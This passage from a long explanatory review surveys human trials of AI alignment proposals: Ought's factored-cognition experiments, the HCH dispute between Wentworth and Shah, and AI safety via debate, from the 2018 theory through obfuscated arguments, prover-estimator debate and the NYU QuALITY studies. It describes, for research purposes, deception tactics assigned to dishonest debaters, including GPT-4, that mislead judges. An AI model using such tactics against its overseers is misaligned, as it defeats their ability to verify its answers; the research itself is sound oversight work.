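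One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it referred to them as "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the expert arguing against the claim could use only short quotations, and no single short passage was enough to show this. Ought planned to let such experts explain their objections in their own words. That might have solved the problem in this case, but some reviews convey their opinion through the combined effect of several paragraphs, which is hard to reproduce in pieces.

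Ought does not seem to have published another trial in this series. It had also begun automating the splitting with a system built on GPT-2, an early language model, which broke up factual questions, looked up the parts and got about 30% right. It then turned to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Ought's *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held in August 2022, gives an example of how Elicit might work. To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, Elicit could work through smaller questions in turn: whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention placebos, and what each of those paragraphs says.

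By then more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit. But researchers already know which parts make up a question like that one, so Elicit's popularity is little evidence of whether anyone can split an unfamiliar problem. Looking back, Ought wrote that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the task or the mechanism was to blame.

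### Evidence from ordinary organisations

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several start-ups, thought the answer had always been obvious. In the summer of 2022 he published a deliberately uncharitable essay, warning that it gave his intuitions and not his considered judgment. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He thought real bureaucracies work badly, even though most people in them are honestly trying to help, because clean ways of dividing a problem are rare and hard to find.

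One of his examples was writing a contract. A business owner knows what they want and a lawyer knows the law, but together they usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. People have had centuries to solve this problem and could make a lot of money by solving it. A commenter with experience of engineering teams agreed, writing that ten people can design a better device than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other, because the best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change the algorithm. The commenter said a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not do it.

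Wentworth also cited the relay. A participant had told him that players kept repeating work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched the published account. But Goldhaber and Evans also describe a puzzle that players solved by quickly building on each other's work, so his conclusion that they had "utterly failed" to split problems up goes further than the evidence.

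Rohin Shah, whose newsletter had summarised Christiano's views, replied that an AI version would differ from a human organisation in several ways, one being that copies of an AI trained for a task would share the organisation's goals, which typical employees don't. Wentworth asked why AIs trained to imitate people would be any different. He also thought good intentions would not be enough, because a huge tree would produce many false but persuasive messages, and others higher up might pass them on because they were persuasive. Shah answered that he was imagining an AI that simply tries to do its task, without a person's other desires, and acknowledged that getting such an AI was probably the hard part. His first reply therefore depends on training that none of these trials had tested.

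Shah also argued that copies of one AI need to work out a cooperation protocol only once, while a human organisation has to teach its procedures to every new employee. Wentworth accepted this, but wrote that if the scheme depended on it, the proposals should give it a much more central role, and testing it on people should be a high priority. Shah suspected that the relay players would have done much better if they had agreed on a protocol in advance, though he wasn't very confident.

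Shah's third point was that a large enough organisation could use strategies no human organisation could. If each worker can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) workers. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend any failing method by suggesting it might start working at an enormous scale. Shah conceded that size helps only if larger groups at least slightly outperform smaller ones.

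A small experiment on an AI system gives some support to both. EleutherAI, an open research group, gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When the model worked in steps, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it answered directly, it got 15%, 4% and 2%. Splitting the problem up helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly because a single mistake could make the final answer wrong. Later models are far better at arithmetic, but any long chain of steps has the same weakness unless something catches the errors.

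Wei Dai had criticised iterated amplification for years, but he thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists explain most of the waste in organisations by assuming that their members have different interests. Dai argued that the theory should predict much less waste if everyone wanted the same thing, so the failures of real organisations may be weak evidence about a tree of copies. Wentworth replied that people also need to know what a choice would require others to give up, and that start-ups of about 20 people had plenty of coordination problems even when nobody was trying to take undue credit.

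Another commenter described a shared household that spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating which risks its members could take. The housemates had trusted each other from the start, but most of the negotiation stopped only after they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Dai accepted that working out costs takes effort, but pointed out that HCH has unlimited free labour. The example makes it hard to believe that shared goals remove the problem, but it doesn't show whether enough labour would.

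### A prediction made before the relay

Shah had expected the relay result, which was a better reply to it than any of these differences. He reproduced a Facebook comment he had written before anyone played, about a puzzle on cube numbers that Shlegeris thought he could probably solve alone in five hours. Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, which would mean over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. His intuition was that they would never finish unless one of them happened to be an expert who could solve it in ten minutes.

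Shah thought a 45-minute problem was "much more doable", but he still found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore everyone else's notes, see the answer, and leave instructions for the others to program it. The participant later described something close to this to Wentworth, who congratulated Shah on the prediction.

An advance prediction is worth more than a later excuse because its author can't adjust it to fit the result. Suppose Wentworth's view gave the relay a 95% chance of going badly and Shah's gave it 90%. If it did go badly, someone who began undecided should be only about 51% in favour of Wentworth's view. If Shah's view had given it a 40% chance instead, that figure should be about 70%. After a bad result, anyone defending factored cognition can say their view also made that result likely, but Shah could show a prediction he had written beforehand.

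However, Shah predicted the players' behavior better than their success rate. The only figures in his comment were for a five-hour puzzle, which would have needed more than five times as many hours as the entire relay used. Most of the relay's puzzles were of the easier kind, for which he gave no success rate.

Wentworth also recalled making a prediction. He said that in the summer of 2019 he asked Christiano what the fallback plan would be when Ought's experiments "inevitably fail completely", and Christiano answered that he would return to more foundational research. But the relay had ended in November 2018 and Ought had already published its score, so Wentworth could only have been predicting the results of the later trials. The film-review results were mixed.

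### What success would have looked like

A view that predicts a failure isn't refuted by it, but that gives nobody a reason to believe the view unless it also predicts a success that its critics don't expect. Shah wrote in 2022 that he would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had had 30 minutes, even on harder problems, but he could find no earlier record of saying so. He also imagined that a group of copies of himself would do much better than he could alone, provided they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought the same about a small team of copies of himself, so that result would not have distinguished their views. They disagreed about very large groups, which nobody can assemble from people.

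Christiano's 2018 prediction of good demonstrations was clearer, but it had failed. Ought expected five-level trees to reliably settle more claims than two-level trees, but does not seem to have published a test of this. In another discussion, someone observed that iterated amplification might work even if nobody could ever show people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. A defender of the scheme agreed, and thought Ought had picked tasks where success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks where failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

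Wentworth complained of a similar problem in a separate argument about HCH. Whenever he named a difficulty, someone replied that the people in the tree could do something to avoid it. He thought this implied a long, unstated list of things they would have to do, and he wanted the whole list in advance. The other researcher replied that of course there was such a list, and that the scheme includes people precisely because nobody can write it all down. That may be a sensible reason to include them, but it also means that after any failed trial, someone can say that the wrong people took part.

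A member of Ought thought both sides could go on forever finding real-world examples for and against splitting up problems, and asked what preregistration (publishing a study's methods and planned analysis before collecting the data) would look like in alignment research. Wentworth objected that the existing world offers far more evidence than new experiments, at far lower cost. He was right about the amount of evidence, but he and Shah had drawn different conclusions from the same organisations, so more examples were unlikely to settle the matter. Ought had already listed preregistration among the improvements to its film-review trial.

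### What the trials left untested

The relay tested whether programmers of varying skill, many of them new to the game, could split up puzzles in ten-minute turns. Ten minutes is within the range Christiano allows in his texts. But under iterated amplification, once a team has worked out how to test for prime numbers, a later worker can ask the AI. A relay player had only the notes and had to spend part of the ten minutes reading them.

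No model learned from the relay teams or the film-review judges, so these trials could not test distillation. They bear on an earlier step, in which people produce good examples of splitting questions to teach an AI. Four solved puzzles would not have provided many. A tester could connect the two steps by training a model on the best notes from one relay, letting the next players consult it, and comparing them with players who had only the notes.

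## Debate: its rules, its authors' own trials and what a test must include

Trials of factored cognition need many people, because someone who has seen the whole problem can no longer work on one isolated piece of it. Debate explores a similar tree of questions but follows only one path through it. In 2021 Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate with Christiano at OpenAI, told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that a tree of 30 pieces takes 30 people, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge. Debate therefore needed few enough people for its originators to run human trials themselves. They rewrote many of its rules during these trials, so a tester who builds only what the 2018 paper describes is testing a version they had already found inadequate.

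### The game as published in 2018

In the simplest version that Irving and colleagues set out, two AIs play a zero-sum game. Both see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, before the judge picks a winner.

The AIs learn by self-play, holding a very large number of debates and adjusting towards whatever wins. People could not judge that many debates, so a second model would learn to predict their verdicts and judge in their place most of the time. After training, the AI can simply give its opening answer without a debate, because it has learned to choose an answer it can defend.

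Some of the rules differ from those of ordinary debating. A debater can win by refuting a single point, even if the opponent made several. A debater who switches to a new argument loses, so the AI that recommended Alaska for a holiday can't switch to Hawaii after its opponent proposes Bali. These rules keep debates short, because the judge never has to weigh everything that both sides could have said. Irving and colleagues thought judges might find the single-point rule unintuitive and need explicit instructions. Without them, judges in a test may score the exchange as an ordinary debate.

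The debate proposal doesn't require either player to lie, but in experiments researchers usually assign one player the wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues did. They reasoned that if an honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an AI that learns to play well enough will become honest.

### What perfect players could achieve

To work out what debate could do in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, the program can answer only fairly easy questions. If one AI gives it a solution to check, it can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. A reply from a second AI lets it answer still harder questions, as does each additional turn.

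If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, and both AIs play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose an AI called Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers have to add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and she has to split that half too.

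| Range in dispute | Alice's number | True number | How Alice splits it | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge only has to check some addition and notice that 9 is 3 × 3. For a range of about a million numbers, Alice would need only 20 splits. If she had told the truth at the start, she could have made every split truthfully, and Bob would have had nothing to attack.

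Irving and colleagues presented these results as an analogy, since neither people nor real AI systems play perfectly. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which Bob needs because he has to know in every round which of Alice's numbers is wrong. In the theory, harder questions also need longer debates, but it doesn't give the number of turns a person would need to judge a question about a short story.

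### Recognising a digit from a few pixels

The 2018 paper gives numerical results for one experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The players could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them.

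| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins if the liar can change digit | Honest wins if the liar must name a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For the last column, the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies about a picture. Making the liar commit to one digit in advance accounted for about two thirds of the improvement with four pixels and about half with six, so a tester who overlooked that rule would have thought debate much weaker. The rule that players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit probably helped the liar, because if the liar called a 5 an 8, the honest player couldn't point to the gap.

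These players were untrained and chose each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows that honesty has an advantage when both sides play this game very well, but not that training would produce such players. Irving and colleagues also had people argue informally about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found that lying was extremely difficult, though harder questions soon gave a different result.

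### OpenAI's trials with people

*Writeup*, published in early 2020, describes the trials that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. Irving was one of the four main researchers. He and Christiano are two of debate's three originators, so nobody can blame the failures on a misreading of the proposal.

The researchers eventually used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One is about whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. At first the debaters wrote free text, taking turns to make statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation of a right or wrong answer.

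They gave up on this version because even very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, ask another one instead, or keep repeating the most convincing part of the argument. Christiano later advised the New York group that longer exchanges would probably work, but his own team had already seen exchanges with several turns fail (on physics questions). The team had concluded that debates needed more structure as well as more turns.

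The team replaced the statistical comparisons with a target of having judges find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They then ran debates, looked for what went wrong, changed the rules and tried again. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it doesn't test a fixed set of rules.

Under the new rules, each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. A debater could accept or contest an objection. The next round covered only one contested objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the final round. This made it harder to change the subject, but the debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, and the dishonest one could exploit vague words.

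In one debate, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't imply that water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make water spill over, but they don't displace more. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step under attack.

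Cross-examination was meant to stop this. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what it meant. The copy has no record of the debate after that point, so it can't pick the meaning that would now help. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes all of PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples.

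Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the team suggested two substitutes. One was to replay the debate from an earlier point whenever an answer surprised the other side, which depends on good faith. The other was to have a teammate who had left the room answer the question, but the team had not tried this when it published. An outside group with human debaters would have to choose a substitute, because without one the dishonest side would regain one of its best tactics.

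### Practised debaters and invited opponents

In August 2020 Barnes publicly invited outsiders to play the dishonest side and try to beat the team's trained honest debaters. She wanted people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that some dishonest strategy should win. She also offered $30 an hour to new honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more.

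The team expected the better answer to win if its defender understood why it was good and had practised the honest strategy, so the honest debaters needed training. If an honest beginner loses, the dishonest opponent may simply be better at debating. Barnes later explained to Filan that the transcript of one debate is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser played reasonably well and raised the relevant criticisms.

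To become judges, applicants had to get all five questions on a critical reasoning test right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that they could follow an argument but still found the debate questions hard. The judges had five minutes to judge the final round.

Inviting sceptics made it harder for the team to overlook a weakness, but the team still supplied the questions, rules, judges and honest debaters. The invitation could show whether the rules withstood attack, but not whether another group could reconstruct the experiment from the published text.

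### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often make an obfuscated argument, where both debaters know there is an error but neither can find it.

Barnes had run into this while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater she could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one squirts further. As the honest debater she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where the error was.

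People can construct such arguments deliberately. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, F is true.

F is false, so one of these claims must be false. If A is false, it is the first claim, and if A is true, it is the second. Nobody knows whether A is true, so nobody knows which claim to attack. The debater can defend each claim the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims and exactly one is false, so an honest debater who picks one to attack has less than one chance in a thousand of picking the false one.

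The judge can't reject every long argument that the other side suspects of containing an error, because honest arguments can be long too, and a liar can claim to suspect an error in them. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of some honest arguments about physics, each already had around 30 parts. The judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a part to favour the honest side.

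The problem follows from the 2018 proof's assumption of unlimited computing power, and Irving had raised it in general terms years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create it in ordinary debates about physics. They concluded that debaters could not reliably find flaws in very large arguments. The two researchers would trust an argument only if a random search would turn up an error whenever the argument was wrong. An argument could meet this condition by being short enough to search, or by staying correct unless it contained many errors.

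*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes obfuscation as emerging naturally in these trials. Barnes was more cautious when she spoke to Filan in 2021. She said the team had constructed some arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not shown experimentally, in a way that should necessarily convince others, that the tactic works. Anyone can check that the logical recipe is sound, but nobody had measured how often it would work against a practised opponent and a careful judge.

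### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offered a partial solution. Its guarantee covers debaters with limited computing time, but they must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This gives up much of the benefit of following a single path through the argument.

In June 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way to keep that benefit. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge. Apart from a small opening reward, Alice scores only by correctly identifying errors in Bob's estimates.

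Bob no longer has to find the hidden error. Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 claims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks, his estimate is probably off by only one percentage point, so she gains very little.

But Bob could cast the same slight doubt on every part of a true argument. The main assumption, called stability, is that an honest Alice can find an argument that survives this. If each part's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. If all 100 parts have to be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each can be enough to defeat the conclusion. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the parts, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is 4, so the same doubts make the conclusion at most 4% likely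 to be wrong. An honest Alice with only fragile arguments will lose, which makes the method less useful but doesn't let a liar win.

Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question correctly. Training has to bring the debaters close to an equilibrium in which Bob responds almost as well as he can to Alice's strategy, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. According to the theory, Alice's average score should fall below a known threshold if training has failed. That threshold may be hard to detect in practice. When ρ is 4 and the argument is three levels deep, it is only 1/256 of a point, while the final round alone can be worth up to a whole point.

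The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who had not written that version but are co-authors of the revised paper of July 2026, found and corrected the error. They could do this because the definition and the proof were published. A reader cannot disprove a requirement for a "good enough" judge in the same way.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, none of whom wrote the 2018 paper, also published a simpler protocol in 2026. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, she loses immediately. Otherwise he draws one part at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues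 with that part.

For example, Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support a method, and says that 66 do. If she is lying about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she had said 50, a single false one could overturn the majority, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. The rules stop her from relying on such a narrow margin.

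Bob only has to understand how the parts combine, and doesn't need to know which are false. For every question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the 2025 guarantee holds only on average. The chance of catching a lie still shrinks with each level. With three levels and ρ at 4, it is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of catching a liar. That is far fewer than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of a three-level tree in which every claim has 99 parts.

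Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking people questions. This makes precise what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020 about trusting only robust arguments. So if the only good argument for an answer is a long chain in which every link must hold, debate could fail on that question without contradicting the theory. To tell whether a question is of this kind, a tester has to know how the parts of the argument combine. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on this at the start, which is easy for a majority vote but much harder for an interpretation of a short story.

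### The conditions and their dates

Experimenters can use this checklist when designing a test. The last column compares each condition with the New York group's report of April 2022.

| What the guarantees require | Who stated it, and when | Before or after April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained debaters, close to the point where neither can gain by changing strategy | Irving and colleagues, May 2018. Barnes asked for practised human debaters in August 2020 | Before |
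| Enough rounds to reach a claim the judge can check | Irving and colleagues, May 2018 | Before |
| A competent judge | Irving and colleagues, May 2018, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, February 2019 | Before |
| Cross-examination, or another way to hold debaters to one story | Barnes and colleagues, early 2020. The 2025 protocol instead asks Alice for her final evidence without showing her the debate | Before; the 2025 substitute came after |
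| Questions whose arguments people can check piece by piece, with debaters able to find the errors | Barnes and Christiano, December 2020, as a limit they had run into | Before |
| Conclusions that survive a few errors in the pieces, if the debaters can't find them | Barnes and Christiano, December 2020, informally. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gave a definition in June 2025 and a corrected one in July 2026 | Informally before, exactly after |

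Most of these conditions were published before the New York group reported its result, so an originator who cited them afterwards would not be inventing an excuse. But the early texts give few numbers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate may help judges above some threshold of ability and make things worse for those below it, but calls this only an intuition. Nobody had said where the threshold was, so a tester could choose judges carefully and still be told afterwards that they weren't good enough.

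The exact stability condition came after the outside tests of 2022 to 2024, so those testers couldn't have designed their experiments around it. It may still explain some of the failures in those tests. To check, someone could sort a new set of questions by how fragile their best arguments are before running any debates, then see whether debate fails mainly on the questions with fragile arguments.

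## Debate tested on human judges by other groups

The New York University group at first had to use people as debaters, because the language models of early 2022 could not argue well about a long text. In under two years, the group went from two negative results to a positive one on similar questions. It also changed several things, including what it compared debate with, so it is hard to say which change led to the positive result.

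### One argument on each side

Parrish and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They wanted to know whether people could answer the questions reliably without spending the 20 minutes or so it takes to read a story. They hired 14 experienced writers, who read the stories in full. For each question, one writer defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one, each using at most 500 characters and three short quotations. A writer whose answer was chosen by a judge earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

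The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the whole story in front of them. They saw it alone, with the writers' quotations, or with both quotations and arguments. On about half of the questions, most people who skimmed the story had chosen the wrong answer, which most people who read it in full had named the best of the wrong options. Judges got 68% of these questions right with the story alone and 73% with quotations added. Adding arguments as well didn't improve on this (72%). According to Bowman, people with unlimited time get about 90% right.

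Time pressure probably doesn't explain the result, since judges in a pilot did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120, and most judges in the main experiment finished early. Mistrust may have mattered more. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had chosen to ignore the arguments, some of them after finding the arguments misleading. Parrish and colleagues also pointed out that neither writer replied to the other. As a result, nobody told the judge what was wrong with the misleading argument.

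Parrish and colleagues thank only funders in their acknowledgements, and mention no advice from Irving, Christiano or Amodei, the originators of debate.

### What Barnes and Christiano expected

Barnes replied to Bowman's post with examples from debates she had run about a short story. Her group had concluded from these trials that debate would not work robustly on questions such as whether a passage has some implied meaning.

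One reason was that debaters often couldn't say why they read a passage as they did. Another was that the evidence may be spread over many quotations. If ten quotations each weakly support an answer, the honest debater has to weigh each one, and then show that they add up and don't just repeat the same clue. Barnes nevertheless guessed that the New York debates had failed simply because they were too shallow.

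Christiano thought the new questions exposed clearer failures than the trials Barnes described, and were a good basis for work on more sophisticated rules. He predicted that debates with several turns could handle these questions, and said it would significantly change his view if they couldn't. He added that some other method might well be easier to get working.

Barnes and Christiano, who had worked on the same team, both suspected that the debates were too short. But if longer debates also failed, an outside tester could infer from Barnes's trials that this was normal for stories, or from Christiano's comment that it was important news. To decide between these, the tester would need to know how many of the questions were about implied meanings, and neither Barnes nor Christiano had said.

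Bowman wrote that a debate with one turn needs an extremely careful judge. He predicted that several turns would demand less of the judge, particularly one who could help to steer the debate. He already accepted that debate would sometimes fail. He hoped to find kinds of question on which it often reaches an answer, and to have it end in a draw whenever it doesn't reach the right one.

### One counter-argument each

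Later the same year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) published a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They reused the arguments from the earlier study and hired writers to attack them. The judges were better this time, since the group tried out 32 freelancers and kept the best 16. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain.

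With the story and quotations, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.5% of the time. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that debate helped. The group then changed the payments so that abstaining paid better unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Judges still chose the wrong answer about 13% of the time, with or without the arguments, so debate did not help them abstain when they would otherwise have been wrong.

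The writers had done what the researchers asked. In a sample the researchers checked, 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the argument they were attacking. The researchers also noticed that the dishonest writer was at a strong disadvantage on questions with a factual answer, while the two sides were more evenly matched on questions that asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. They suspected that interpretive questions made the task especially hard for debate, much as Barnes had found with implied meanings.

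Whether these debates met Christiano's condition depends on what he meant by "several turns". They had two turns, and they failed. But he had warned that debates might need to get pretty complicated, and these were about as simple as a debate with a reply can be. The people who wrote the first arguments had finished before the criticism was written, so they never answered it, and the judge couldn't ask questions. It would be hard to argue that Christiano had committed himself to debates like these.

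Bowman didn't claim that he had. He called the study a quick check on whether longer debates on the same task would be worthwhile, and said his group was still broadly optimistic about debate, "but not on this task" and not with so little time and discussion. Christiano did not comment on the second result in that thread, so it is unclear how many turns he had in mind.

The two-turn paper has no acknowledgements. Christiano's and Barnes's public comments on the first experiment are the only advice from the OpenAI team known to predate the second experiment.

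### Longer debates about a hidden story

The group kept using QuALITY despite Bowman's remark about the task, but changed almost everything else. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used a hidden-information setting, where the judge could see only the debaters' arguments and their quotations from the story. The software marked genuine quotations, so a debater could lie about the story but couldn't pass off an invented line as a quotation.

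Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. The judge then stated how likely each answer was, asked questions if necessary, and either ended the debate or took a small penalty for another round. Each debater could write 750 characters a round, of which 250 could be new quotations.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who is 95% sure of the right answer scores about −0.17, and one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores about −4.4. Judges therefore do best by reporting their real confidence and stopping when another round is unlikely to change it much.

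For comparison, the group introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge had as much to read as in a debate.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. A dishonest consultant fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage.

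The evidence for the ten-point gap is moderate. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if debate had no advantage (p = 0.04), and the result barely changed when the group allowed for differences between judges. But the group invented consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, so the debates and consultancies involved different mixes of people at different stages of practice. The average score was −1.24 for consultancy and −0.89 for debate, not much better than the −1 for admitting ignorance at once. Judges in both were overconfident when they were wrong.

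It also matters who the judges were. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. The two most accurate judges were authors, who were right in all 36 debates they judged. The other judges were right in about 80% of theirs. Perhaps anyone could reach 100% with enough care, as the authors tend to think, or perhaps people who have spent a year designing debates know something about judging them that they haven't written down. Training new judges using only written instructions would help show which explanation is right.

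The group also tried GPT-4, then a leading language model, as debater and consultant. Human judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Debate can't help much against deception that judges already see through. Current models argue far better, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

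Michael and colleagues thank Irving, Christiano and Barnes for feedback on a draft, so two originators of debate read the paper before publication. This doesn't show that they approved the design before the group collected the data. In the slides for a talk that December, Bowman also thanks all three for "contributions or advice" on a series of projects, but doesn't say who helped with which.

### Why the result changed

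| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Open-ended (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument per side, then one counter-argument each from new writers | As many rounds as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average |
| Judge's view of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
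| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters themselves, in turn |
| Judge's questions | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Story and quotations, no arguments | Story and quotations, no arguments | One expert, dishonest half the time |
| Right answers, debate against comparison | 72% against 73%, on about half of the questions | 72% against 75% | 84% against 74% |

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why their debates helped when the earlier ones hadn't. First, a debate could always continue. Debaters who know which turn is the last can save a lie for it, because nobody will be able to answer. Second, judges could ask about whatever confused them. Third, the story was hidden from the judges. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so pay the arguments little attention.

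The number of rounds alone probably explains little, as the average debate in 2023 lasted only 2.7 rounds. Those debates were not very complicated either, so Christiano may have overestimated how elaborate debates needed to be.

The table also shows a change in what debate was compared with, which Michael and colleagues leave out of their list and which may be the most important change. In 2022 the group tested whether arguments add anything to a quick look at the story with the key passages marked. In 2023 it tested whether two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert. Debate could easily fail the first test and pass the second. The judges in the two-turn study who saw no arguments were right about 81% of the time when they gave an answer. The 2023 questions were probably harder, so that figure can't be compared directly with 84%, but it suggests that the early judges already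 had much of the help they needed.

When the 2023 paper came out, a forum reader thought that the effect was surprisingly small and that the authors had overstated it. The lead author replied that a debate experiment can easily miss a real benefit. The earlier experiments had used a simpler form of debate and a smaller gap in knowledge. Even the new gap was only a story that takes half an hour to read, and each debate required about two hours of people's time, which kept the sample small.

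One could object that these explanations are hindsight, since the same group had thought the one-turn experiment worth running, and reasons for a failure are easy to find once a different experiment has worked. But two of the explanations came well before the group had any positive result. Parrish and colleagues suggested in the first paper that debate might need several turns, and Bowman wrote about the judge's influence in April 2022. The evidence is weaker for the third explanation, that the judge could see the story, because neither 2022 paper lists it among the reasons for the failure. The group did decide to hide the story before collecting the 2023 data, so the new experiment could at least have counted against that guess.

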